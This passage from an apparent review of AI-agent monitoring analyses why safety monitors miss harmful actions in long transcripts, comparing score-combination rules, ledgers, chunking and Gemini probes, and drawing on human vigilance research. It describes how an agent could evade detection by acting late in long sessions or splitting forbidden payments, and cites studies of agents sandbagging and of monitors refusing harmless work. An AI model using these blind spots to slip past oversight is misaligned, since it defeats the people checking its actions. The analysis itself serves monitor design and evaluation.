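These results matter for security because an agent could escape notice by waiting. An attack that the monitor would catch in the first hour might get through after a day of honest work. All the attacks in the study occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and Martin and Roger expect that attacks spread over a whole session could be even harder to catch.

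### Two explanations for the same misses

The study shows that hits fall as transcripts get longer, but it can't show how much of the fall is lost sensitivity. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the false-alarm rate precisely, and the models' true/false answers give no scores for drawing an ROC curve.

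A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions in short transcripts, with a 2% false alarm rate, but catches only 50% in long ones. The miss rate rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%, which is well within the range that Martin and Roger report.

| Transcripts | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | 0.20 |
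| Long, if false alarms stay the same | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Long, if false alarms fall somewhat | 50% | 0.3% | 2.75 | 1.37 |
| Long, if only the criterion moves | 50% | 0.01% | 3.70 | 1.85 |

The last row follows from the formula for d′. At a hit rate of 50%, z(hit rate) is 0, so d′ stays at 3.70 only if z(false-alarm rate) is −3.70, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. All three rows for long transcripts meet the 2% limit on false alarms, but a new threshold would restore the original performance only in the last.

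About 150 clean long transcripts with no false alarms would be enough to reject a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would show that the monitor had become more reluctant to flag. To show that reluctance was the whole explanation, an experimenter would have to establish a rate near 0.01%, which takes nearly 30,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms. At hundreds of thousands of tokens each, these would be very expensive to run, so graded scores are the practical alternative.

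The weakness in the middle is better evidence of lost sensitivity. When Martin and Roger moved the malicious command through the full transcript, the models were worst at spotting it near the middle. Clean transcripts contain no such command, so the same false-alarm rate applies wherever the command is placed. If the models catch fewer commands in the middle than at the end, d′ must therefore be lower in the middle. The same reasoning applies to the position results in *LongGuard*, but it doesn't explain why the monitors miss actions at the very end of a long session, where position should make them easier to detect.

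The reminders may have helped the model connect its instructions with a suspicious command, or they may have made it more likely to flag anything. Measuring false alarms with and without the reminders would help distinguish these explanations.

### Harmless work that looks suspicious

In *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) describe almost the opposite problem. They adapted a task from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent does an ordinary job and may also pursue a hidden goal. The job is to read a user's emails, work out what she owes her friends and pay them. In the harmful versions, the agent pays the wrong person, splits a forbidden payment into smaller ones or ignores a restriction on spending.

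The researchers lengthened the trajectories to more than 50,000 tokens, mostly by adding searches of emails and files, and paired each harmful trajectory with a matching harmless one. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, read each trajectory and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the monitors sometimes gave harmless trajectories higher scores than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference between harmful and harmless scores, which the paper calls the suspicion gap, had almost disappeared by 50,000 tokens.

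These results suggest a loss of sensitivity, even though "paranoia" sounds like a response bias. If the monitors had only become more suspicious of everything, scores for harmful transcripts would have risen too, and the gap between harmful and benign scores would have remained, at least until the scores reached the top of the scale.

Length may not be the only cause. In two of the four kinds of test, the share of added material jumped from at most 10% of the trajectory to about 47% at exactly 30,000 tokens, because the original trajectories were about that long. In the scoring guide, the recommended score for actions that seem only loosely related to the task was 3, and many of the added searches may have fitted this description. The monitors may therefore have reacted to the searches' apparent irrelevance as much as to the length. Irrelevance can't explain everything, because the gap also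 collapsed in the test with split payments, where added material never exceeded about 10%.

The researchers' remedy is a ledger, a short record of the facts relevant to one kind of violation, such as whom the user meant to pay and who received the money. One model extracts these facts from the full transcript, and another scores only the ledger. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, improved little on the harder tests.

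The first stage still reads the whole transcript in one pass, so its success suggests that the models could find the facts in a long transcript when they knew which ones to look for. But the comparison was uneven, because only the ledger's instructions named the check to perform. *Critical or Compliant?* found that listing types of error can greatly raise d′ without any ledger. A fairer test would also name the check in the ordinary monitor's instructions.

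### A gap in means and the AUC

The suspicion gap is measured in points on the rating scale, while d′ divides that gap by the standard deviation of the scores. A gap of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d′ of 2, but a gap of 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a d′ of 1.

This matters for the ledger because its second stage was told to give a 1 when the record showed a pass and a 4 or 5 when it showed a clear failure. If it gave only 1s and 4s, the gap would be three times the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A gap of 1.5 could then mean 75% hits and 25% false alarms, with a d′ of 1.35, which is much better than chance but too weak for most uses. The gap alone doesn't show whether the ledger separates the trajectories better than this.

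Yang and colleagues argue that AUC is insufficient for long transcripts because it does not measure paranoia. The table shows a test of this claim using invented scores and a fixed threshold of 2.25.

| Situation | Benign mean | Harmful mean | Standard deviation | Gap | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 7% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 69% |
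| Benign scores rise to the harmful mean | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 93% |
| Benign scores rise and all scores bunch together | 2.5 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 93% |

They are right that AUC alone can miss a large increase in false alarms, as in the second row, but the suspicion gap misses it too. Both measures detect the monitor's loss of discrimination in the third row. The measures differ only in the last row, where the gap suggests that the monitor has failed, while the AUC correctly shows that it still ranks the items as well as before. Raising the threshold to 2.75 would restore the original error rates.

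Reporting the AUC at each length, along with the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, would therefore cover both problems better than reporting the gap. Yang and colleagues did plot AUCs, which were generally steadier across lengths for the ledger than for the ordinary monitor. That steadiness is better evidence of a real gain in discrimination than the larger gap is. Each combination of length and position had only 20 trajectories, so single points on those curves are uncertain.

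*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests ledgers that serve several policies at once on a larger set of trajectories, 300 from SHADE-Arena, half of them harmful. It compares the ledgers with monitors that reread the transcript for every policy. The median trajectory is 27,800 tokens long, so most are too short to show whether a ledger protects against the problems that appear beyond 30,000 tokens.

### Monitors that hold up

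Length does not harm every monitor. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tests whether monitors can detect when a chatbot serving several customers leaks one customer's data to another. In the main version of the test, a leaked value looks just like a correct one, so a monitor that sees a single transcript can only guess. Xu therefore also showed the monitors a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and gave them a rule to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs.

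Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns for seven models. With one transcript and no rule, average accuracy necessarily stayed at about 50%. With both runs and the rule, five models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from nearly perfect accuracy on short sessions to barely better than chance on the longest, losing up to 39 points. The average over all seven models declined smoothly, a pattern that no individual model showed.

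A developer therefore can't infer a monitor's performance on long sessions from its performance on short ones, or from another model's decline. The result is less informative about which kind of error increased, because Xu reports balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. A monitor with 95% hits and 5% false alarms would lose 39 points of balanced accuracy if its threshold became so strict that it caught only 12% of leaks, even if its d′ stayed the same.

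The models in that test, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. The test's 64 turns of simulated tool calls were probably also far shorter than the sessions Martin and Roger used, so the five stable models might still fail at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) also found no general decline, but over a much smaller range of lengths. Its monitor checks whether an agent is still doing the task the user authorised. The table shows the monitor's F1 scores by trajectory length, with Qwen3.5-9B as the underlying model. "Drift" means the agent leaves its task. "False progress" means it takes plausible steps that are unnecessary or poorly supported.

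| Length | Trajectories | F1 for drift | F1 for false progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 steps | 78 | 100% | 40% |
| 6 to 10 steps | 112 | 100% | 61% |
| 11 to 18 steps | 58 | 96% | 77% |

The improvement on false progress is probably due in large part to the mix of tasks. Desktop tasks made up 17% of the shortest group and 48% of the longest, and false progress was much easier to detect in them (F1 of 75%, compared with 31% in financial tasks and 18% in medical ones). He and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

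Their monitor also works step by step instead of reading the transcript in one pass. A language model describes each step as it happens, and fixed rules update a running record of what the agent has done and what it has left to do. The results suggest that a running record can work over a dozen steps, but they aren't evidence that one-pass monitors can handle long transcripts.

The same study included a judge that read the finished record at once. Its average F1 for drift was 30%, close to the 29% for a judge that saw one step and the 32% for one that saw three. The trajectories averaged eight steps, so there was little opportunity for dilution. He et al. conclude that extra context helps only if the monitor knows what to compare the trajectory with.

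### Newer models and missing verdicts

Newer models can be very good at finding planted material in a full transcript. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), judge models had to identify messages that researchers had planted in harmful conversations. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 it answered, but refused the other 741. The test did not vary length, so it doesn't show whether these models would avoid the misses that Martin and Roger found in their predecessors. The judges were also told to look for planted messages, which makes the task easier than general monitoring.

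A monitor can fail in a third way, by giving no verdict. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every trajectory of up to 40,000 tokens in the test with split payments, apparently because it treated the request as one for help with money laundering. *LongGuard* reports that four guardrails produced unreadable answers for between 6.5% and 40% of the longest inputs, and counts these answers as errors.

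Measured error rates depend on how developers count missing verdicts. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 71% of the conversations if refusals count as failures, and in 100% if refusals are excluded. Treating every refusal as an alarm would protect against misses, but would add a false alarm whenever the monitor refused to judge harmless work. A test of long transcripts should therefore report refusals and unreadable answers separately for harmful and harmless items at each length.

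## Scores combined over many steps

Many monitors score a trajectory in parts. Probes score every token, and *StepSafe* (2026) describes a shift among agent monitors from judging finished trajectories to judging each action before it runs. These monitors need a rule for combining many scores into one decision. Depending on the rule, a longer trajectory can produce more misses or more false alarms, even if the monitor scores each step as accurately as it would in a shorter one.

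### Averaging the scores

Suppose a trajectory has n steps whose scores vary independently with standard deviation σ. In a harmful trajectory, k of the steps have scores raised by μ. The average score then rises by μk/n, and its standard deviation is σ/√n, so

d′ = μk/(σ√n)

A single harmful step that stands out by four standard deviations gives a d′ of 4 on its own, but only 0.4 when scores are averaged over 100 steps and 0.18 over 500. At 500 steps, the averages of harmful and benign trajectories are almost the same, so no threshold can reliably separate them.

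Averaging works much better when the harm continues. If a fixed share f of the steps is harmful, k = fn and d′ becomes μf√n/σ, which grows with length. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes both cases for a detector of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In a window of W queries, the signal grows like √W if the backdoor fires often, but W − 1 clean queries dilute a single activation. Detection depends on how many triggered queries a window contains. With five queries per window and a quarter of all queries triggered, a window contains 1.25 triggered queries on average, but about 24% of windows contain none.

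### Flagging on the highest score

The other common rule flags a trajectory if any step crosses the threshold, which amounts to using the highest score. An isolated harmful step no longer fades, but every harmless step is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of p and the steps are independent, the rate for the whole trajectory is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of flagging each benign step, a benign 500-step trajectory has a 39% chance of a false alarm. To bring that down to 1%, developers would have to reduce the per-step rate to about 0.002%, which means raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations above the benign mean. The monitor would then catch 46% of harmful steps with a d′ of 4, down from 82%.

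The ROC curve for whole trajectories is now worse, although the monitor discriminates between individual steps as well as before. If the developers keep the same threshold, the monitor flags 89% of trajectories that contain one harmful step, partly because the harmless steps also trigger alarms. Anyone who saw only the trajectory verdicts would calculate that d′ had fallen from 4.0 for a single step to 1.5 for 500 steps, and c from 1.1 to −0.5. The monitor would seem to have become less able to discriminate and much quicker to flag, even though only the number of steps had changed.

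The table compares the two rules with the false-alarm rate for the whole trajectory held at 1%. It covers harm that raises one step's score by four standard deviations and harm that raises every step's score by 0.2 standard deviations.

| Steps | One obvious step: hits by maximum | One obvious step: hits by average | Slight rise everywhere: hits by maximum | Slight rise everywhere: hits by average |
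|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 14% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 500 | 46% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 98% |

Real failures often lie between these extremes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares rules for combining step scores on 13 datasets, where the aim was to detect failed runs rather than harmful ones. The maximum score was best or tied for best on only three datasets, and the mean of the three highest scores was significantly better on three of the other ten. Averaging a few high scores helped in arithmetic, where a wrong answer mildly disturbs several steps, while the maximum remained competitive on agent tasks, where the single step at which the agent gives up dominates. The differences were modest, with a gain of up to 0.04 in AUC on the largest arithmetic dataset.

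### False alarms in step-by-step checking

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight language models check 237 numbered solutions to hard physics problems for errors. In one condition, a model received a solution one step at a time, without the later steps, and flagging any step counted as flagging the solution. False-alarm rates ranged from 3% for Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

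Even the 3% false-alarm rate would be a problem in long trajectories. If each solution had eight steps and errors were independent, the rate per step would be 0.4%. Over 500 steps, the monitor would flag 88% of clean trajectories.

The physics experiment is weaker evidence of accumulation than it appears from the 82% figure. The averages over the eight models imply a false-alarm rate of 35% when they checked step by step and 34% when they read the whole solution. The hit rate fell from 62% to 58%. DeepSeek V4 Flash also passed only two of the flawed solutions when it read them whole, so it was probably quick to flag in any format. The stepwise prompt told the models to assume that earlier steps had already been checked, which may have made them flag each step less often. Hiding the later steps also removes evidence, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, so the comparison does not isolate the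 effect of the rule.

### When steps resemble each other

Steps in one trajectory are rarely independent. An agent testing a network for security holes will take suspicious-looking steps throughout the task, while one formatting a spreadsheet may take none.

With the maximum rule, correlation between steps means that fewer trajectories have a false alarm than the formula predicts, because false alarms cluster in the same trajectories. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.5, the 39% false-alarm rate in the example drops to about 11%. The threshold then doesn't have to rise as far to restore a 1% rate, so the monitor loses fewer hits.

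Correlation is much worse for averages, because errors that steps share do not cancel out. If every pair of steps has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

which approaches ρσ² instead of zero as n grows. In the last row of the table, the slight rise everywhere gives a d′ of 4.5 if the steps are independent, but only 0.28 if the correlation is 0.5. A long trajectory therefore contains less evidence than its number of steps suggests.

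### Setting the threshold on whole trajectories

Developers can choose a threshold without modelling these correlations. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest score in each benign calibration trajectory and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share α of such maxima should exceed it. Because each maximum comes from a real trajectory, it already reflects how the steps are correlated. To guarantee this false-alarm rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) benign trajectories. At 95% confidence, a 1% false-alarm rate requires 299 trajectories and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995. With fewer, the method sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never flags anything.

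The guarantee applies only if trajectories in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration set. For example, if steps are independent, a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of 50-step trajectories gives them on 9.6% of 500-step trajectories.

Sadhuka and colleagues also replace the highest score with a measure that accumulates evidence across steps. They use past runs to estimate how likely the sequence of scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one, and they raise an alarm when the ratio of the first likelihood to the second is high enough. Several mildly bad scores can together trigger an alarm, which cannot happen under the maximum rule.

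The test used agents that might give wrong answers, not harmful agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. The accumulated ratio caught 78% of failures with 31% false alarms, while a threshold on the raw scores, set by the same procedure, caught 36% with 12%. The difference in hits exaggerates the gain because the ratio also raised more false alarms. But d′ is about 1.3 for the ratio and 0.8 for the raw scores, so the ratio seems to discriminate better. That advantage may not hold at the much lower false-alarm rates that safety monitors need.

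*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to prefer the more complex method. It compared two versions of E-valuator with a single threshold set to limit the false-alarm rate for whole sequences. On mathematical solutions, the single threshold caught about as many errors as the E-valuator version that reliably kept to the permitted false-alarm rate, and it caught them earlier. On harmful content, each method had the higher hit rate on one of two datasets.

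The scores probably mattered more than the rule. The hit rate was close to 100% on one harmful-content dataset, where the underlying classifier had been trained to detect harm token by token, but stayed below 80% on the other, where Llama Guard supplied the scores. The datasets differ too, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap. Schirmer and colleagues also note that one fixed threshold does not adjust for any tendency of the scores to change over a sequence.

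### Gemini probes on very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how different combination rules behave when prompts become hundreds of times longer. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts, and none were long. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss, and used that threshold in every test.

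The long test prompts were short requests surrounded by or joined with code from GitHub repositories. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from the tokens:

- The mean linear probe gives each token a score and averages them.
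- The rolling exponential probe uses the same kind of token scores but keeps a running average, in which the newest token has half the weight and older ones fade by half at each step. Its output is the highest value that this average reaches.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that it learned in training.

The study reports error rates but not d′ or c. The last two columns of the table come from applying the standard formulas to its results on ordinary benign traffic and attacks, first for short prompts and then for long ones. The two Gemini models at the bottom read the prompt and give a verdict, so they have no combination rule or adjustable threshold.

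| Monitor | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% → 0.5% | 86.3% → 0.9% | 3.4 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 2.5 |
| Rolling exponential probe | 1.01% → 13.55% | 88.6% → 98.3% | 3.5 → 3.2 | 0.56 → −0.51 |
| Attention probe | 0.3% → 0% | 90.0% → 12.1% | 4.0 → about 2.1 | 0.7 → about 2.2 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% → 1.2% | 91.4% → 97.0% | 3.8 → 4.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% → 1.7% | 90.3% → 95.2% | 4.4 → 3.8 | 0.9 → 0.2 |
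| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% → 1.2% | 90.6% → 98.7% | 3.8 → 4.5 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% → 0.2% | 88.6% → 44.6% | 3.7 → 2.7 | 0.6 → 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% → 0.7% | 91.4% → 93.9% | 4.1 → 4.0 | 0.7 → 0.5 |

The mean linear probe lost nearly all its ability to discriminate, as the averaging formula predicts. When a harmful request goes from filling a 100-token prompt to making up 100 of 900,000 tokens, the formula divides d′ by √9,000, or about 95. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a monitor with a d′ of 0.2 catches less than 2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

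The rolling exponential probe's criterion accounted for most of the change. The probe caught more attacks in long prompts than in short ones, but it also flagged about one in seven long benign prompts. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, raising the threshold could bring false alarms back to 1% while the probe still catches about 81% of attacks.

Its false alarm rate also rose much less than it would have if tokens were independent. With independent tokens, making the short benign prompts 90 times as long would have raised a 1% rate to about 60%, even if those prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens. The code in a repository is probably similar enough that one part rarely sets off an alarm when the rest does not.

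On long prompts, the attention probe mostly flagged too little, although the study, in arguing for new designs, says such probes flag too much there. The researchers also tested a version trained in the same way that used a maximum instead of the weighted average at test time. Misses on long attacks fell from 88% to zero, while false alarms rose from zero to 44%. The researchers chose the trained probe and its threshold separately for each version, so the two differed in more than how they combined scores, but both changes are in the direction the formulas predict.

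Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost sensitivity and also shifted toward not flagging. Because it has no numerical threshold, developers would have to change its prompt to make it flag more. The researchers tried nine prompts with the Gemini models on short inputs. The prompts mostly traded misses for false alarms, and none reduced both compared with the original.

### How far the Gemini figures can be trusted

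The short and long attacks came from different sets of requests, so part of each change in d′ may reflect easier or harder requests rather than length. Several monitors have a higher d′ on long prompts, which suggests that the long test may have been easier in some respects. The calculation also assumes that scores for attacks and for harmless prompts have equal spreads, and this can't be checked with only one operating point in each condition.

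Some of the counts behind these estimates are also small. The published percentages for most monitors are consistent with a set of about 231 long attacks, of which the mean linear probe caught two. Sampling error in that hit rate alone means the probe's d′ could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.7. The attention probe had no false alarms on long prompts, so its d′ and c there depend on the correction for extreme rates. The contrast between the mean and rolling exponential probes holds despite these uncertainties, but the difference between 3.8 and 4.1 for the rolling attention probe means little.

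### Better rules or longer training

The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Averaging smooths out isolated noisy tokens, and taking the maximum keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting a short harmful passage.

The researchers also tried MultiMax, which gives each token several scores, finds the highest value of each score over the whole prompt and adds these maxima. It missed almost no long attacks, but the standard version wrongly flagged 8% of long benign prompts, and a version with twenty sets of scores wrongly flagged 82%.

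AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tested about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax on its own. The resulting probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to choose which designs to keep, so the probe's result on long prompts is not purely due to generalising from short ones.

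Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked. It had the lowest overall error of any probe in the study, a weighted 2.4%, compared with 2.5% for the AlphaEvolve probe and 2.6% for the rolling attention probe. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The small gain in accuracy is hardly worth that cost if a different rule can do nearly as well.

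### Transcripts cut into chunks

Language models can score parts of a transcript too. A small, preliminary test from a 30-hour project sprint in 2026 compared two ways of using GPT-4.1 mini as a monitor. In one, the model scored the whole transcript for deception from 0 to 100. In the other, it scored chunks of 20 consecutive messages, and the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. Both methods used a threshold of 50.

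The 553 transcripts came from MALT, a dataset published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. None was longer than 150,000 tokens. Of the transcripts, 293 were benign and the other 260 showed sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could. Among the sandbagging cases that the whole-transcript monitor missed, the chunked monitor caught about 93% of those in which the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it pretended to be a weaker model, and 45% of refusals. The chunked monitor did worse than the whole-transcript monitor on only one transcript.

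The chunked monitor's only errors were misses. It had more hits than the whole-transcript monitor and raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. This looks like a gain in sensitivity, but the test used only one threshold, and a lower one might have helped the whole-transcript monitor. Chunking also gives the model several attempts at each transcript, so a fairer control would run the whole-transcript monitor the same number of times and take its highest score.

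Neither monitor caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent followed instructions to reason about unusual aspects of the task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up without being told to. Chunking therefore did not help detect the only unprompted kind of sandbagging in the test. METR (2025) warns that the prompted examples in MALT are often obvious and may be unrealistic, and that some sandbagging probably leaves no sign in the transcript.

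Chunks can also separate facts that are harmful only in combination. An agent might split a forbidden payment into several smaller ones. If each payment falls in a different chunk, every chunk may contain only an ordinary transfer, and no rule for combining the scores can recover evidence that no score reflects. Overlapping chunks help when the payments are close together. When they are far apart, the monitor needs to carry information forward, for example in a ledger like the one Yang and colleagues proposed.

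He et al. measured how much a monitor can miss when it scores steps in isolation. They used trajectories in which an agent misused legitimate system tools, so that each step looked normal. They tried nine ways of scoring single steps, each with three models, and the best AUC was 73.5%. When a language model instead scored how far the agent had strayed from its authorised role, goal and evidence, the AUC was 97% to 99%. The lower figure seems to measure how well the scores separate individual steps, and the higher one how well they separate whole trajectories, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

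The better method still represented each trajectory by its most deviant step. Taking a maximum can therefore work even when the evidence is spread out, if each step's score accounts for the user's task and the earlier steps.

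## Human vigilance and what it suggests for long trajectories

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Since the 1960s, psychologists have debated whether observers become less able to tell signals from noise or only less willing to report them. The answer matters for people who review agents' transcripts. The debate also suggests some tests for model monitors, although models do not tire.

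### Mackworth's clock

Research on human vigilance began with British radar observers in the Second World War, who searched for submarines from aircraft over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the observers were well trained and motivated, yet missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Norman Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory.

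Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test, which Mackworth published in 1948. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about 1% of the movements were signals. According to the National Academies chapter, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later studies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

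A half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message. When one arrived after an hour urging them to try harder, their detections rose sharply. Telling them that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline.

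### A stricter criterion

Two papers from 1963 applied signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more conservative, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that d′ fell. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory ran another test with a flash every 3.5 seconds and confidence ratings, and again found no fall in d′. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while d′ stayed the same.

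Klein and Feltmate quote a 1977 review by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, which found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the vigilance decrement and often all of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

Expectations may explain the shift. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes a theory that trainees practise on frequent signals, expect as many on duty, and then adjust to how rare signals are. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies supports this, finding that observers at first reported more signals than there were and that their reports then fell towards the true number. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle", in which observers judge how common signals are from their own reports. A strict observer misses weak signals, concludes that signals are even rarer, and becomes stricter.

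Some strictness is rational when signals are rare. Gawron gives the likelihood ratio at which an ideal observer should start to report a signal. If the two distributions are normal with equal spreads, the logarithm of that ratio is c × d′, so the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(P(noise)/P(signal)) × (V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

Here V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose d′ is 3 and the two kinds of error matter equally. If half of all items are signals, the best c is 0 and the observer catches 93% of the signals. If 1% are signals, the best c is 1.5 and the observer catches only 49%. A lower criterion makes sense if misses are much worse than false alarms, but an observer who has learned mainly that signals are rare may not lower it.

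Rarity also increases misses when people search one picture at a time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the extra misses mainly to a shift in the criterion. Brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion when targets became rare again.

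### Fast events and a remembered standard

Raja Parasuraman thought the conflicting results came from different kinds of task. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is present at once. In a successive task, the observer must compare what is present with a standard held in memory. In 1979, Parasuraman reviewed earlier experiments and found that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, meaning that signals and non-signals together came quickly. An earlier version of the analysis put the boundary for a high event rate at one event every 2.5 seconds.

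Parasuraman then tested the idea with sounds played at 15 or 30 per minute. In the simultaneous task, participants listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Participants rated their confidence after each sound, which gave ROC curves for each of three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, but d′ fell only in the fast successive task.

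A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in many more kinds of task. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and the average effect was 0.73. The effect is the fall in sensitivity divided by a measure of the residual variation in the scores, so it does not mean d′ fell by 0.73.

See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive tasks, which use digits or letters. In successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. In successive cognitive tasks, it shrank slightly as events came faster. People who read transcripts work with symbols, usually at their own pace, so the conditions that produced the largest losses don't match their job well.

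### False alarms close to zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these sensitivity losses were not real. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. When the criterion becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, so calculated sensitivity drops even if only the criterion has changed.

For example, suppose an observer with a true d′ of 4 judges 40 signals and 200 non-signals in each period of a watch. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the non-signal mean in the first period and 4 above it in the last. Hits would fall from about 37 to 20, and false alarms from about one to none. With the log-linear correction, the measured d′ would fall from 3.8 to 2.8, although only the threshold moved.

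To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the non-targets were all names of objects. The other group also saw lures, which were names of creatures without four legs. The lures appeared as often as the targets and drew more false alarms. When the researchers included all the non-targets, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, sensitivity no longer declined, but the criterion still became stricter.

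In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) object that Thomson and colleagues misread earlier research and relied on an untraditional task. The same five critics later repeated the task in a laboratory with 130 people and reported that the original results held up when they used nonparametric and corrected measures (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*). That supports the finding for this task, but it doesn't show that every earlier loss was spurious.

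Other evidence points to the same artefact. In a large study using the ANTI-Vea attention test, sensitivity declined only among participants whose false-alarm rate was near zero from the start. Klein and Feltmate, who describe this result, accept that such artefacts are common but reject the conclusion that sensitivity never falls. They also cite simulations in which A′, an older measure of sensitivity, fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral. A measure with the log-linear correction was much more reliable in those simulations, but the example above shows that it can still mislead when false alarms are extremely rare.

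### Lapses of attention

A third explanation, outside the standard theory, is that observers sometimes stop attending and respond regardless of what is on the screen. Suppose a person with 84% hits and 2.3% false alarms stops attending a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses. Hits drop to 67% and false alarms to 1.8%. The usual formulas would show d′ falling from 3 to 2.5 and c rising from 0.5 to 0.8, even though neither had changed while the person was attending.

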